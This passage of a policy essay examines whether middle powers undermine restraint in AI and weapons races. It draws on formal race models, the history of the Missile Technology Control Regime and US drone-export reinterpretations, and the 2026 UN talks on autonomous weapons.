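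The result about information is the least trustworthy. Teams in the model know exactly how capabilities are distributed, but real rivals that cannot see each other's progress may assume the worst. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. The finding about the number of competitors has better support, because the same review cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

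### How far behind a laggard is

In the Armstrong model, when every team knows all teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. A team that is behind can make the leader less careful but cannot win by taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that restriction. In its model of a race between two states, each state gradually learns more about a technology and in every period can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state its best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both.

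A laggard's behaviour depends mainly on its enmity towards the leader and on how well its cruder version works. If it is hopelessly behind, it waits, and overall risk is often lowest. If it is close enough for a gamble to succeed and would hate to lose, it deploys early. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete without cutting corners. If its enmity is only moderate, the laggard holds back while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

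A laboratory experiment supports the idea that competitors who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. People playing a game for small stakes are a weak guide to how governments behave, but the result rules out the simplest explanation, that only a person's general taste for risk matters.

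Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would both choose to pause work on superintelligence. Two of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In "Subversion", one of their four scenarios, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

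In their formulas, whether both states pause depends heavily on the gap between them. If the winner takes everything, both states consider losing control of the AI twice as bad as winning is good, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both follow the same policy, then the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the two are exactly level, each pauses as long as it expects the other to pause, so the obstacle is trust, which diplomats can help build.

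### Whether a middle power is a racer, a supplier or neither

Roussel and colleagues include only two states and expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause. Armstrong and colleagues add teams whose capabilities are drawn from the same range as everyone else's, so any of them might come first. Most middle powers would not be like these teams. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone's capability is known, a country far behind the top two changes nothing, because only the gap between those two matters.

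Middle powers were not far behind the great powers in the weapons described here. Israel fielded the Harpy before any great power is publicly known to have had a counterpart. But race models assume a finish line and a decisive prize for reaching it, and the Harpy gave Israel no such prize. Other countries copied it, bought it or did without. Race models fit a single breakthrough better than a cheap munition that dozens of states can eventually make.

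A middle power can also change the gap between the racers by supplying them, but the models differ on the effect. In the Armstrong model with full information and an enmity of 1, a supplier that helps the second team cut the leader's advantage from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. In the Roussel example, helping the laggard draw level makes a mutual pause possible. Stafford and colleagues find that either can happen. They consider whether middle powers should help a laggard catch up, or help a leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They caution against treating either strategy as general advice, and think reducing the enmity between the rivals may well do more good.

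Iran's sale of Shaheds to Russia is the clearest example of a middle power supplying a great power in this way. It gave Russia a cruder weapon that worked well enough to use at once, and Stafford and colleagues expect a hostile laggard to stop waiting when it has such a weapon. But Russia was fighting Ukraine at the time, not racing the United States to master a technology.

Most middle-power exports go to buyers that are not racing anyone. Selling a South Korean sentry gun to a Qatari air base or a TB2 to a West African army does not change the gap between the United States and China. In these sales the middle power is an outside supplier, as in the leakage example. It can weaken an agreement not to sell without affecting the race between the great powers.

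## A test case: limits on exporting missiles and drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the closest thing to a direct test of this argument. While its members promised restraint, China, Israel and Turkey sold drones around the world, and the United States, which had proposed the regime, then loosened its interpretation of the rules. In 2025 an American official cited competition from Turkey and China as the reason.

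### The 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram line

The G7 countries negotiated the regime in secret and announced it on 16 April 1987. They worried about states that were developing both ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons, and about Soviet sales of Scud missiles in the Middle East. They set the threshold at missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, which argues for scrapping much of the regime, quotes a history by Richard Speier that traces the payload and range thresholds to a Pentagon working group in June 1983. A staff member at a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state could build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The range came from Korea, the smallest theatre where planners expected such missiles to appear. A commander there would want to launch from well behind the Demilitarized Zone at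 targets well beyond it, so the shortest useful range was about 300 kilometres. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) gives a simpler explanation, that the thresholds were based on the Scud's performance. The practical result is the same under both accounts, because in 1987 the Scud was the only widely sold ballistic missile above the thresholds.

Anything over the line is in Category I. The guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever the buyer wants them for, and members should approve them only rarely. Category II covers less sensitive parts and technology, and complete missiles and drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load. Members decide those sales case by case. The guidelines forbid outright only the export of factories for Category I weapons.

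The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding with no legal force, though news reports often call it a treaty. It has no inspectors and no penalties, and no member can veto another's sale. By the regime's own account, its "no-undercut" policy requires members only to consult each other before making a sale that another member has refused. CSIS describes the policy as a promise to refuse such sales.

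The regime covers drones because a pilotless aircraft can carry a bomb one way, as a cruise missile does. Alberque and Wright date their inclusion to 1992, though the 1987 list already contained target drones and reconnaissance drones above the line. In 1992, members extended the regime's purpose from nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones. Because these can weigh far less, many more aircraft could deliver them. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) notes that members now had to judge a buyer's intentions as well as a machine's capability.

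The table shows where some well-known drones fall, based on the approximate payloads their makers advertise. All of them can fly more than 300 kilometres. The last column applies the speed test that the United States adopted in July 2020 and replaced in September 2025.

| Drone | Made in | Payload | Presumption of denial under the guidelines | Under the American reading of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
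| MQ-9 Reaper | United States | 1,700 kg | Yes | No |
| Akıncı | Turkey | 1,500 kg | Yes | No |
| Kızılelma (jet) | Turkey | 1,500 kg | Yes | Yes |
| Wing Loong II | China | 480 kg | Just under the line | No |
| TB2 | Turkey | 150 kg | No | No |

### Members, half-members and outsiders

The regime has 35 members. Russia joined in 1995, Turkey in 1997, Ukraine in 1998, South Korea in 2001 and India in 2016. Iran and North Korea have never joined.

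China and Israel are also outside the regime, but both have said they will follow its rules. China agreed in 1992 to adhere to the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). It promised in 2000 not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and it applied to join in 2004. Members turned it down because Chinese firms were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea. Israel has committed to export controls consistent with the regime. Alberque and Wright call both countries self-declared adherents, but the official list of adherents on the MTCR's *Membership* page includes only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia.

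Turkey, the middle power that has sold armed drones to the most buyers, is a full member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It could sell the TB2 freely because the drone carries less than a third of the Category I payload. The Akıncı's payload puts it in Category I, yet Turkey has sold it to several countries, including Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Saudi order, placed in 2023, included technology transfer. If that transfer extends to a complete production line, it would fall under the only absolute prohibition in the regime's guidelines. Turkey could argue that the Akıncı is a slow propeller aircraft of the kind the United States had already decided to exempt.

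### How Washington changed its reading

For years the United States sold its large drones only to a few close allies, including Britain, France and Italy, and turned down Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 2017 it gave the other members a paper proposing looser rules for some drones, and in March 2018 it proposed moving slower drones to Category II.

Ford (2020) made the case in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as an assistant secretary of state. He wrote that the rules shut members out of a growing market and left non-members "free to sell whatever they wish to whomever they wish". He argued that restraint therefore no longer kept drones from spreading and left the market to the sellers who cared least about proliferation. This is almost exactly the leakage argument, but the sellers Ford named were China and Iran.

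Members discussed the proposal at nine formal meetings over more than two years. The regime changes its rules only by consensus. Ford complained that this let a single country hold up a reform indefinitely, and gave the example of "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", presumably Russia.

On 24 July 2020 the United States announced unilaterally that it would treat certain drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Cruise missiles and fast combat drones remained subject to the presumption of denial. Ford's legal argument was that evidence can overcome a presumption of denial, just as it can overcome the presumption of innocence. That is a fair reading of the word, but overcoming the presumption in advance for a whole class of aircraft largely abandons the idea that approvals should be rare.

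Kimball (2020) reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* that critics expected other exporters to follow the American example and make their own exceptions. Kimball also reported that Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center doubted the change would win much business, since buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I had never covered.

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025 it also gave officials more discretion to approve any Category I export, including missiles, to certain partners. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The presumption of denial does not apply to fighters, so it would no longer apply to drones. An official told Reuters that the policy would put American drone makers in first place "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu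 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

### What the 2025 change added

Reuters reported that the new policy unlocked a sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia (Stone and Catchpole, 2025, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*). This is hard to reconcile with the earlier change, because the MQ-9 flies at well under 800 kilometres an hour, so Washington had been able to treat it as Category II since July 2020. In March 2025, six months before the new policy, the State Department approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs to Qatar, which Breaking Defense (2025) described as potentially the first sale of that drone to the Middle East. Qatar signed in May. General Atomics, the manufacturer, had been discussing a very large Saudi order since at least February 2025.

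The new policy may still have helped because, according to CSIS, the 2020 policy came with conditions that slowed approvals. It most clearly helped makers of jet-powered drones meant to fly beside crewed fighters, because those drones were too fast for the 2020 exemption. *Trump reportedly plans to revise 1987 treaty to allow US drone exports* (2025), a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, explains that officials timed the change to benefit those companies. Turkey's competitor in that class, the Kızılelma, was still a prototype.

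A year later there was little public evidence of new buyers. India agreed in August 2026 to lease two MQ-9Bs for $203 million (Singsit (2026), in *India leases two MQ-9B SeaGuardians in $203m deal*), but India is an MTCR member and had ordered 31 of the drones in 2024, under the older policy. A proposed MQ-9B sale to the United Arab Emirates had stalled, and President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025 did not revive it. The drone had been exempt for nearly five years by then, so something other than the MTCR was evidently holding the sale back.

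The United States has also relaxed its controls on smaller and civilian drones. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to send civil drones to certain allies without an individual licence. In August it raised the flight time at which a national security restriction begins from 30 minutes to three hours, while tightening controls on sales to some countries under sanctions and embargoes. According to the law firm Steptoe, the August rule was partly meant to catch up with drones already available worldwide. Here foreign supply clearly shaped the rules, but that supply was largely commercial, and China dominates the commercial market.

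### China as the outside supplier

The best evidence on who undercut American restraint is a 2022 study by Horowitz and colleagues, which covers 1994 to 2019. From 2011, non-democracies led democracies in seeking and obtaining armed drones, which the study attributes to China's arrival as an exporter. Democracies allied with the United States had some chance of buying American drones or getting American help, but many autocracies had no chance of buying armed drones until China began selling them regardless of the buyer's type of government. Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq, all American partners, bought Chinese drones.

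This supports the claim that an outside supplier can defeat another state's restraint, but not that a middle power can, because China is a great power and America's main rival. China was also partly inside the regime because of its 1992 promise. The Wing Loong II, one of its best-selling armed drones, has an advertised payload only 20 kilograms below the Category I threshold, so China could sell it and say it was keeping that promise. However, press and expert reports also name China as an exporter of Category I drones.

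The data end in 2019, just as Turkey's sales were taking off. A study that ran to 2026 might well find that Turkey had become the more important supplier, particularly in Africa. But the American campaign to change the rules began in 2017, when Turkey had exported almost no armed drones, so Turkish competition cannot have caused it. In July 2020 American officials were still blaming China and what the White House called "countries outside of the MTCR", and Turkey was a member.

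### Other reasons to loosen

American drone makers wanted these changes regardless of foreign competition. *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* (Kimball, 2020) describes nearly a decade of lobbying, which began as sales to American defence and intelligence agencies levelled off and intensified in 2017. The companies' main argument was that customers would turn to China. The competition was real, but the companies would have mentioned it even if it had been slight, so the effects of lobbying and competition are hard to separate. The companies' influence is clearer in August 2026, when the White House put a 100 per cent tariff on many imported drones weighing 25 kilograms or more in the same week that the Commerce Department eased drone exports, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). A wish to build up American manufacturers explains both measures,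 while fear of losing customers abroad explains only the export rule.

Demand from the Gulf and Washington's warmer view of the Gulf states also mattered. President Biden took a harder line on arms for Saudi Arabia in 2021 because of its war in Yemen, but relations improved after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and again under Trump. In September 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of F-35 fighters to the kingdom (Defense News' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026)). The MTCR has never covered crewed aircraft, and neither Turkey nor China was going to sell Riyadh a fighter as good on the same terms. A government willing to approve that sale would probably have approved the drones even without Turkish competition.

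Opinion about missiles has also changed. CSIS recalls that American officials in the late 1970s wanted to list ballistic missiles among "weapons of ill repute", and argues that they have since become ordinary weapons that allies need in large numbers. American policy towards South Korea moved the same way. Washington limited Seoul's missiles to a range of 180 kilometres in 1979, relaxed the limit in stages as the North Korean threat grew, and dropped it in 2021. No outside supplier was taking American missile sales in Seoul, so leakage did not cause this loosening.

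Russia's use of Iranian drones and North Korean missiles against Ukraine is at odds with its membership of a group meant to limit missile proliferation, but it does not explain the American proposal, which came five years before the 2022 invasion. Russia's probable part in blocking consensus helps to explain why the United States acted alone in 2020, but not why it wanted looser rules.

CSIS makes a stronger version of the leakage argument, that American refusals created competitors by spurring the drone and missile industries of Turkey, South Korea and Israel. This cannot be true of Israel's drone industry, because Israeli firms were building drones in the 1970s, before the MTCR existed. Turkey's industry also predates the American refusal, though the refusal gave it a more reliable customer. CSIS also blames the MTCR for Ukraine going to war in 2022 with Turkish drones instead of American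 ones. Price is at least as good an explanation, and Washington kept withholding large drones from Ukraine for another reason, the fear that Russia would capture the technology.

Of these causes, Chinese competition and the companies' lobbying best fit the timing of the 2020 decision. In 2025 Turkey gave American officials another argument for a policy they already favoured.

### What the regime has stopped

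The regime's defenders can point to the Condor II, a ballistic missile with a planned range of around 1,000 kilometres that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were jointly developing in the 1980s but never completed. The three countries had money and engineers but relied on companies in Western Europe for much of the technology. When those companies' home governments joined the MTCR and began to enforce it, parts and expertise became harder to get. Egypt pulled out after American investigators exposed an attempt to smuggle materials for the missile. Argentina, under American pressure, cancelled the programme in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993.

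Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan also shelved or ended missile or space-rocket programmes, and Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of admission. How much credit the regime deserves is debatable. Argentina had a new government that wanted good relations with Washington, and South Africa was giving up its nuclear weapons anyway. Alberque and Wright think the regime contributed but was not decisive, and that it can delay a determined state but not stop it. Even CSIS, which would welcome an end to the presumption of denial, credits the regime with doing "tremendous good" against Scud-type missiles.

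The regime has also had many failures. Three countries had cruise missiles in 1987, and by 2021, 23 countries and one armed group had them. Iran and North Korea learned to build missiles and now export them. Still, the Condor II partners could not finish their missile without Western suppliers, and restraint among those suppliers worked for as long as the partners depended on them. The regime did much worse against drones, because their parts are less specialised and several countries outside the G7 could already make them.

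The American changes of 2020 and 2025 loosened limits on drones. The presumption of denial still covers long-range missiles, though officials have had more room to make exceptions since January 2025. The ban on exporting factories also remains in place.

### The Harpy dispute

The United States instead put pressure on a middle-power supplier, Israel, over its sale of the Harpy to China. Israel sold China a batch of these radar-hunting munitions in the mid-1990s, reportedly for about $55 million. In 2004 China sent some of them back to Israel for what Israel called routine maintenance. The Pentagon believed the work was an upgrade and feared that China would use the improved weapons against Taiwan, or against American forces defending it.

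The United States demanded that Israel keep the weapons. Israel said the Harpy contained no American parts, which would have left the United States without its usual legal right to block a transfer. The Pentagon instead cut back cooperation on several projects, suspended Israel from part of the F-35 fighter programme and refused to deal with the top civil servant in Israel's defence ministry.

In 2005 Israel returned the Harpys to China without the upgrade. That August Israel and the United States signed an understanding on arms exports, and by November Israel had rejoined the fighter programme. Israel then set up a separate export-control department in its defence ministry, and a law passed in 2007 required companies to obtain a licence even to market a weapon abroad. Israel is not known to have sold China a major weapon since.

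The MTCR played no visible part. The Harpy's small warhead kept it far below Category I, and Israel was not a member. Washington prevailed because Israel relied on it for fighter aircraft and more than $2 billion a year in military aid. The $55 million contract and its follow-up work were trivial by comparison. Washington also cared intensely about who this buyer was, since it did not try to stop Israel from selling Harpys to India or Turkey.

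The pressure came late, however. China already had the weapons and kept them, and the similar ASN-301 it displayed in 2017 suggests it had learned enough from them to build its own. Such pressure works best before the first delivery, but at that point the great power may not yet know that the weapon matters.

Turkey would be harder to pressure. It accepted expulsion from the F-35 programme rather than give up its Russian air-defence missiles, and its drone exports are worth billions of dollars a year. Washington also does not seem to have tried very hard, perhaps because Turkey's customers include Poland and Ukraine, which it wanted to see armed.

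### The five premises against the record

Middle powers can now make armed drones without parts from the great powers. Turkey, for example, has bought drone engines from Austria and Ukraine and once bought cameras from Canada, none of which is a great power. In the 1980s, middle powers still needed parts from the great powers to make ballistic missiles, and the Missile Technology Control Regime worked largely for that reason.

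Middle powers also want to sell to buyers whom a great power has refused. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates could not get American armed drones, and both now have Turkish ones. But they bought Chinese ones first, so the American refusal would not have kept armed drones from them even if Turkey had never exported any.

It is uncertain whether middle powers sell enough armed drones to make restraint expensive for the United States. Turkey makes more armed-drone deals than any other country, but many of its customers were never going to buy a Reaper. The Qatari package came to $1.96 billion for eight aircraft, or $245 million each including bombs, missiles, radars and support, while Morocco paid a little over $5 million for each TB2. When a poor government buys TB2s, the United States loses some influence but hardly any money. The Reaper's manufacturer, GA-ASI, has not obviously suffered either.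 Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* puts the deals already signed for that model at $12 billion. Washington most regretted losing sales in the Gulf, and it lost those mainly to China.

This case does not fit well with the premise that great powers cannot bring suppliers into an agreement. Turkey has been a member since 1997, Israel promised to follow the guidelines and later gave way under pressure, and even China made a promise. But these commitments did not restrain them much. The threshold was drawn for nuclear missiles and did not restrict the TB2, so Turkey could export it despite being a member. No one enforced the rules on larger drones. Each new member also gained a veto over changes, which made the rules harder to fix.

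The record is mixed on the last premise, that great powers give up restraint because of the cost. The United States stayed in the regime but dropped its main rule for drones, citing foreign competition. It took the decisive step in 2020 with competition from China in mind. The Reaper had been exempt for five years by the time an official named Turkey as a competitor.

China has lost Gulf customers to Turkey but has not dropped its controls in response. In October 2026 its commerce ministry tightened the rules for some higher-risk drone equipment, including autopilots, long-endurance aircraft and certain engines, while easing them for products in wide civilian use (Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). The restrictions took effect on 18 November. Ukraine welcomed them because they cover parts that Russia uses in its Shahed-type drones (The Moscow Times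 (2026), in *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia*). China gives up less by controlling parts than it would by refusing to sell whole armed drones, because it dominates the supply of many such parts and no middle power can easily replace it. Beijing may also use the controls as a bargaining tool.

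## Who has held back rules on autonomous weapons

The United States loosened its rules on exporting large drones, but twelve years of UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding rules to loosen. Russia did most of the blocking and the United States much of the rest. Israel, Turkey and South Korea also resisted binding rules in 2026, as we would expect if middle powers with weapons to sell weaken restraint, but neither Russia nor the United States is known to have given middle-power exports as a reason.

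### How one state can stop the talks

The CCW works by consensus, so an objection from any one of its 128 parties can stop a mandate, a report or even an agenda. Even so, the parties agreed a protocol in 1995 banning lasers designed to blind people, and another in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Neither required the major military powers to give up much. Limits on autonomous weapons would require them to give up a good deal more, since several are building such weapons as fast as they can.

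The consensus rule also makes it hard to tell which states oppose a proposal. Once Russia has objected, another government that dislikes the same proposal can stay silent and remain on good terms with the treaty's supporters. Votes in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, are a useful comparison with how states behave in Geneva.

### The text of 4 September

In 2023 the parties asked their expert group to draft elements of an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of guidelines. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to governments the following week. A machine-made transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records their responses.

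The report includes the definition based on what a system can do. It affirms that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, that complying with it requires human control and judgment, and that people remain responsible for the results. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result".

Supporters of a treaty mostly called the text a start and listed what was missing. Brazil regretted the loss of requirements that autonomous weapons be reliable and predictable and their actions traceable. Norway wanted a person to authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland wanted lawyers to review a weapon again after anyone modified it. The ICRC wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and said both bans had broad support. Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for late and sometimes fundamental changes. Stop Killer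 Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, The Express Tribune (2026) reported.

The missing rule on modified weapons matters for exports because sellers can upgrade drones they have already delivered. The United States told the meeting that the group needed more time to decide when and how to review such changes. In den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements did not mention exports. A treaty built on the September text would probably limit what armies do with autonomous weapons but put few limits on sellers.

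### The Review Conference of 16–21 November

Governments disagreed in Geneva in November over whether to start negotiating rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. In a video message, he asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026, drawing on reporting by NPR and Politico).

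Russia began by objecting to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so governments met informally to get around its veto. The fullest account of the following days is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. It appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so Løvold is not neutral, but the news reports agree with him about the outcome.

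By his account, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that diplomats have not agreed on. On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", a term few people seemed to understand. The majority then moved in stages to a weaker position, from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

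At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report back in 2028.

A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia persuaded the General Assembly to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. But that mandate named a convention, and the Assembly could settle disputes by voting. The November mandate names only an instrument, and Russia and the United States can each reject the result. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons accepted this because they feared leaving with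 nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

China played a quieter part. At the September meeting it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, points out that China says it favours a ban but defines the weapons so narrowly that the ban would not cover those likely to reach a battlefield. Because Russia objected to anything stronger, China did not have to show how much it would accept.

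### What Israel, Turkey and South Korea did

Israel was the most open opponent of the three. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* lists it with the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules that nearly 100 countries supported. In September its delegate welcomed the expert group's report, stressed that the report did not settle what kind of instrument would follow, and offered to continue the discussion.

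Turkey has said less and did not speak in the September debate on autonomous weapons. Hoppenbrouwers reports that Turkey does not support new international law on these weapons and has pointed to ways AI might improve decisions in war.

South Korea was the most conciliatory. It praised the September report, called the expert group the best place for the subject and warned against splitting the work between forums. It also wanted "all major states" in the process. It spoke of future discussions but did not call for negotiations, although Brazil, Mexico and others had explicitly done so.

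Two EU diplomats told Politico that all three states, along with the United States, Britain and Japan, resisted binding rules in November. The diplomats were anonymous, which makes their account weaker evidence, but it fits the three states' earlier statements.

Their votes in the General Assembly have varied more. The December 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The General Assembly's next resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions.

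| State | Vote in December 2024 | Vote in December 2025 | Treaty talks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against | Blocked them |
| United States | For | Against | Wanted five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Opposed binding rules |
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Resisted binding rules |
| South Korea | For | For | Resisted binding rules |
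| The seven proposing states | For | For | Proposed them |

In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, about the same number as before, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

A vote for the 2024 or 2025 resolution committed a government to very little, so South Korea could vote for both and still resist a treaty. The 2024 resolution set up consultations, which 96 states attended the following May. The 2025 resolution urged the CCW to finish its set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" but did not open negotiations. Campaigners called this extremely disappointing in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

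The co-sponsors include Armenia, whose forces Azerbaijan had attacked five years earlier with Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions, and Kazakhstan, which has since contracted to build Turkish drones. Buying from a producer evidently does not oblige a government to vote as producers do.

### Blocking a treaty or sheltering behind those who do

The November outcome did not depend on Israel, Turkey or South Korea, because Russia would have refused the seven states' proposal even if all three had backed it. One reading of the record is still that these producers block rules to protect weapons they make and sell. Israel has certainly tried to shape the rules. In the 2025 talks, SIPRI reports, it joined China, Russia and the United States in insisting that the definition cover only "lethal" systems.

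Calling these three states blockers would require reason to think that one of them would have vetoed a treaty that Russia and the United States accepted. Israel is the most likely to have done so, because it openly opposes binding rules and has fielded the Harpy for decades. But it gave way to the United States in the dispute over China's Harpys. Turkey has been more willing to defy the United States, but it has only abstained in the General Assembly. Any of the three could have stopped the September report and none did, but the report was weak, so this is little evidence that they would accept a treaty.

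A second reading, that the producers shelter behind great powers, fits the evidence better. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against in 2025, the same year the United States switched from voting for to voting against. The timing is weak evidence here too, because the war in Gaza had given Israel its own reasons to oppose limits. South Korea wants every major state to take part, which in effect makes its consent depend on theirs. Turkey fits less well, since it abstained even when the United States was voting in favour.

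South Korea has a real reason for its condition. North Korea has never joined the CCW, so a protocol could bind the army on only one side of the Demilitarized Zone. Singapore, which is not a leading seller of autonomous weapons, argued in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced ones stayed out.

Exports are also probably not the main motive. Hoppenbrouwers found that states near conflicts tend to be less critical of autonomous weapons because they want to acquire them, while Brazil and Mexico, far from likely battlefields, have joined the critics. Japan fits his explanation. It sells few weapons abroad, faces China and North Korea, and is among the resisters, according to the EU diplomats. India, a large arms importer that opposes new law, also fits. Pakistan fits less well. It supports legal limits but is funding its own military AI,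 and it would rather match India than be the only one to hold back.

Both motives apply to Israel, Turkey and South Korea, so their behaviour does not show which matters more. Some arms producers champion the treaty. Brazil, Belgium and Austria all have arms industries, and an Austrian company's engines have powered Turkish TB2s. But none of the three has a well-known autonomous weapon to sell, so they would lose little under a treaty.

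Leakage through middle-power exports hardly came into the debate. At the September meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States asked for time and more technical work. Both countries are building these weapons for themselves, so they would have reason to object even if no middle power had ever exported one.

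### REAIM and the case for middle powers as rule-makers

Some middle powers have tried to write rules of their own. The Netherlands began a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each produced a non-binding declaration. South Korea and the Netherlands also sponsored a separate General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024.

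*Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn) reports that about sixty countries endorsed each of the first two declarations, but only 35 endorsed the third, in 2026. The United States endorsed the second, in Seoul, but not the third. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) notes that China endorsed the 2023 declaration but neither of the later ones, and that Israel and Russia did not endorse the 2026 declaration either. South Korea, Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine did. News reports did not name Turkey as a signatory, but they named only a handful of the 35, so this is only weak evidence that it did not sign.

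Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers to continue the REAIM summits even without the United States or China. Middle powers created REAIM, they argue, and could run it themselves. They say armies are already adopting AI with patchy policies or none, while the UN talks move at a "glacial pace". These armies need help in using AI safely and a place to compare practice. REAIM could provide both, and could take over some of the training once offered under a separate American-led declaration. Horowitz and Kahn would still invite the great powers but not worry much about who came. They accept that this makes a broad consensus less likely, but think it would be a mistake to wait for the United States to settle its policy.

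Hiebert wants something closer to a code of conduct, which middle powers would preserve until the military powers saw its value. He admits that this will not restrain the great powers soon.

The fall in endorsements is a problem for both proposals. Roughly 25 fewer countries signed in A Coruña than in Seoul, and the United States accounts for only one of them. Most of the states that dropped out were the kind Horowitz and Kahn hope will lead. The two suggest that governments unsure of their standing with Washington are reluctant to sign principles it might oppose. If so, many middle powers hold back even when the text is non-binding and mostly common sense.

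Still, REAIM is the best evidence for the third reading, that middle powers can make rules. South Korea signed in 2026 without the United States, its main ally, but has not been willing to do the same with a treaty. It seems to want guidance that armies can adopt while they buy autonomous weapons. That position is coherent, and it suits South Korea's plan to guard its border with fewer soldiers and more machines.

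### A treaty without the main producers

After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. Campaigners had said this for years. Amnesty International UK called for an outside process in 2021, after an earlier review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate.

Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agree, the UN must call a negotiating conference open to all states. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a majority is 65 parties, and 66 had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Some of those 66 may not want to override Russia and the United States. The convention also requires a new protocol to be adopted in the same way as the convention itself, which governments adopted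 by consensus in 1980, so a majority could probably open the negotiations but not conclude them on its own.

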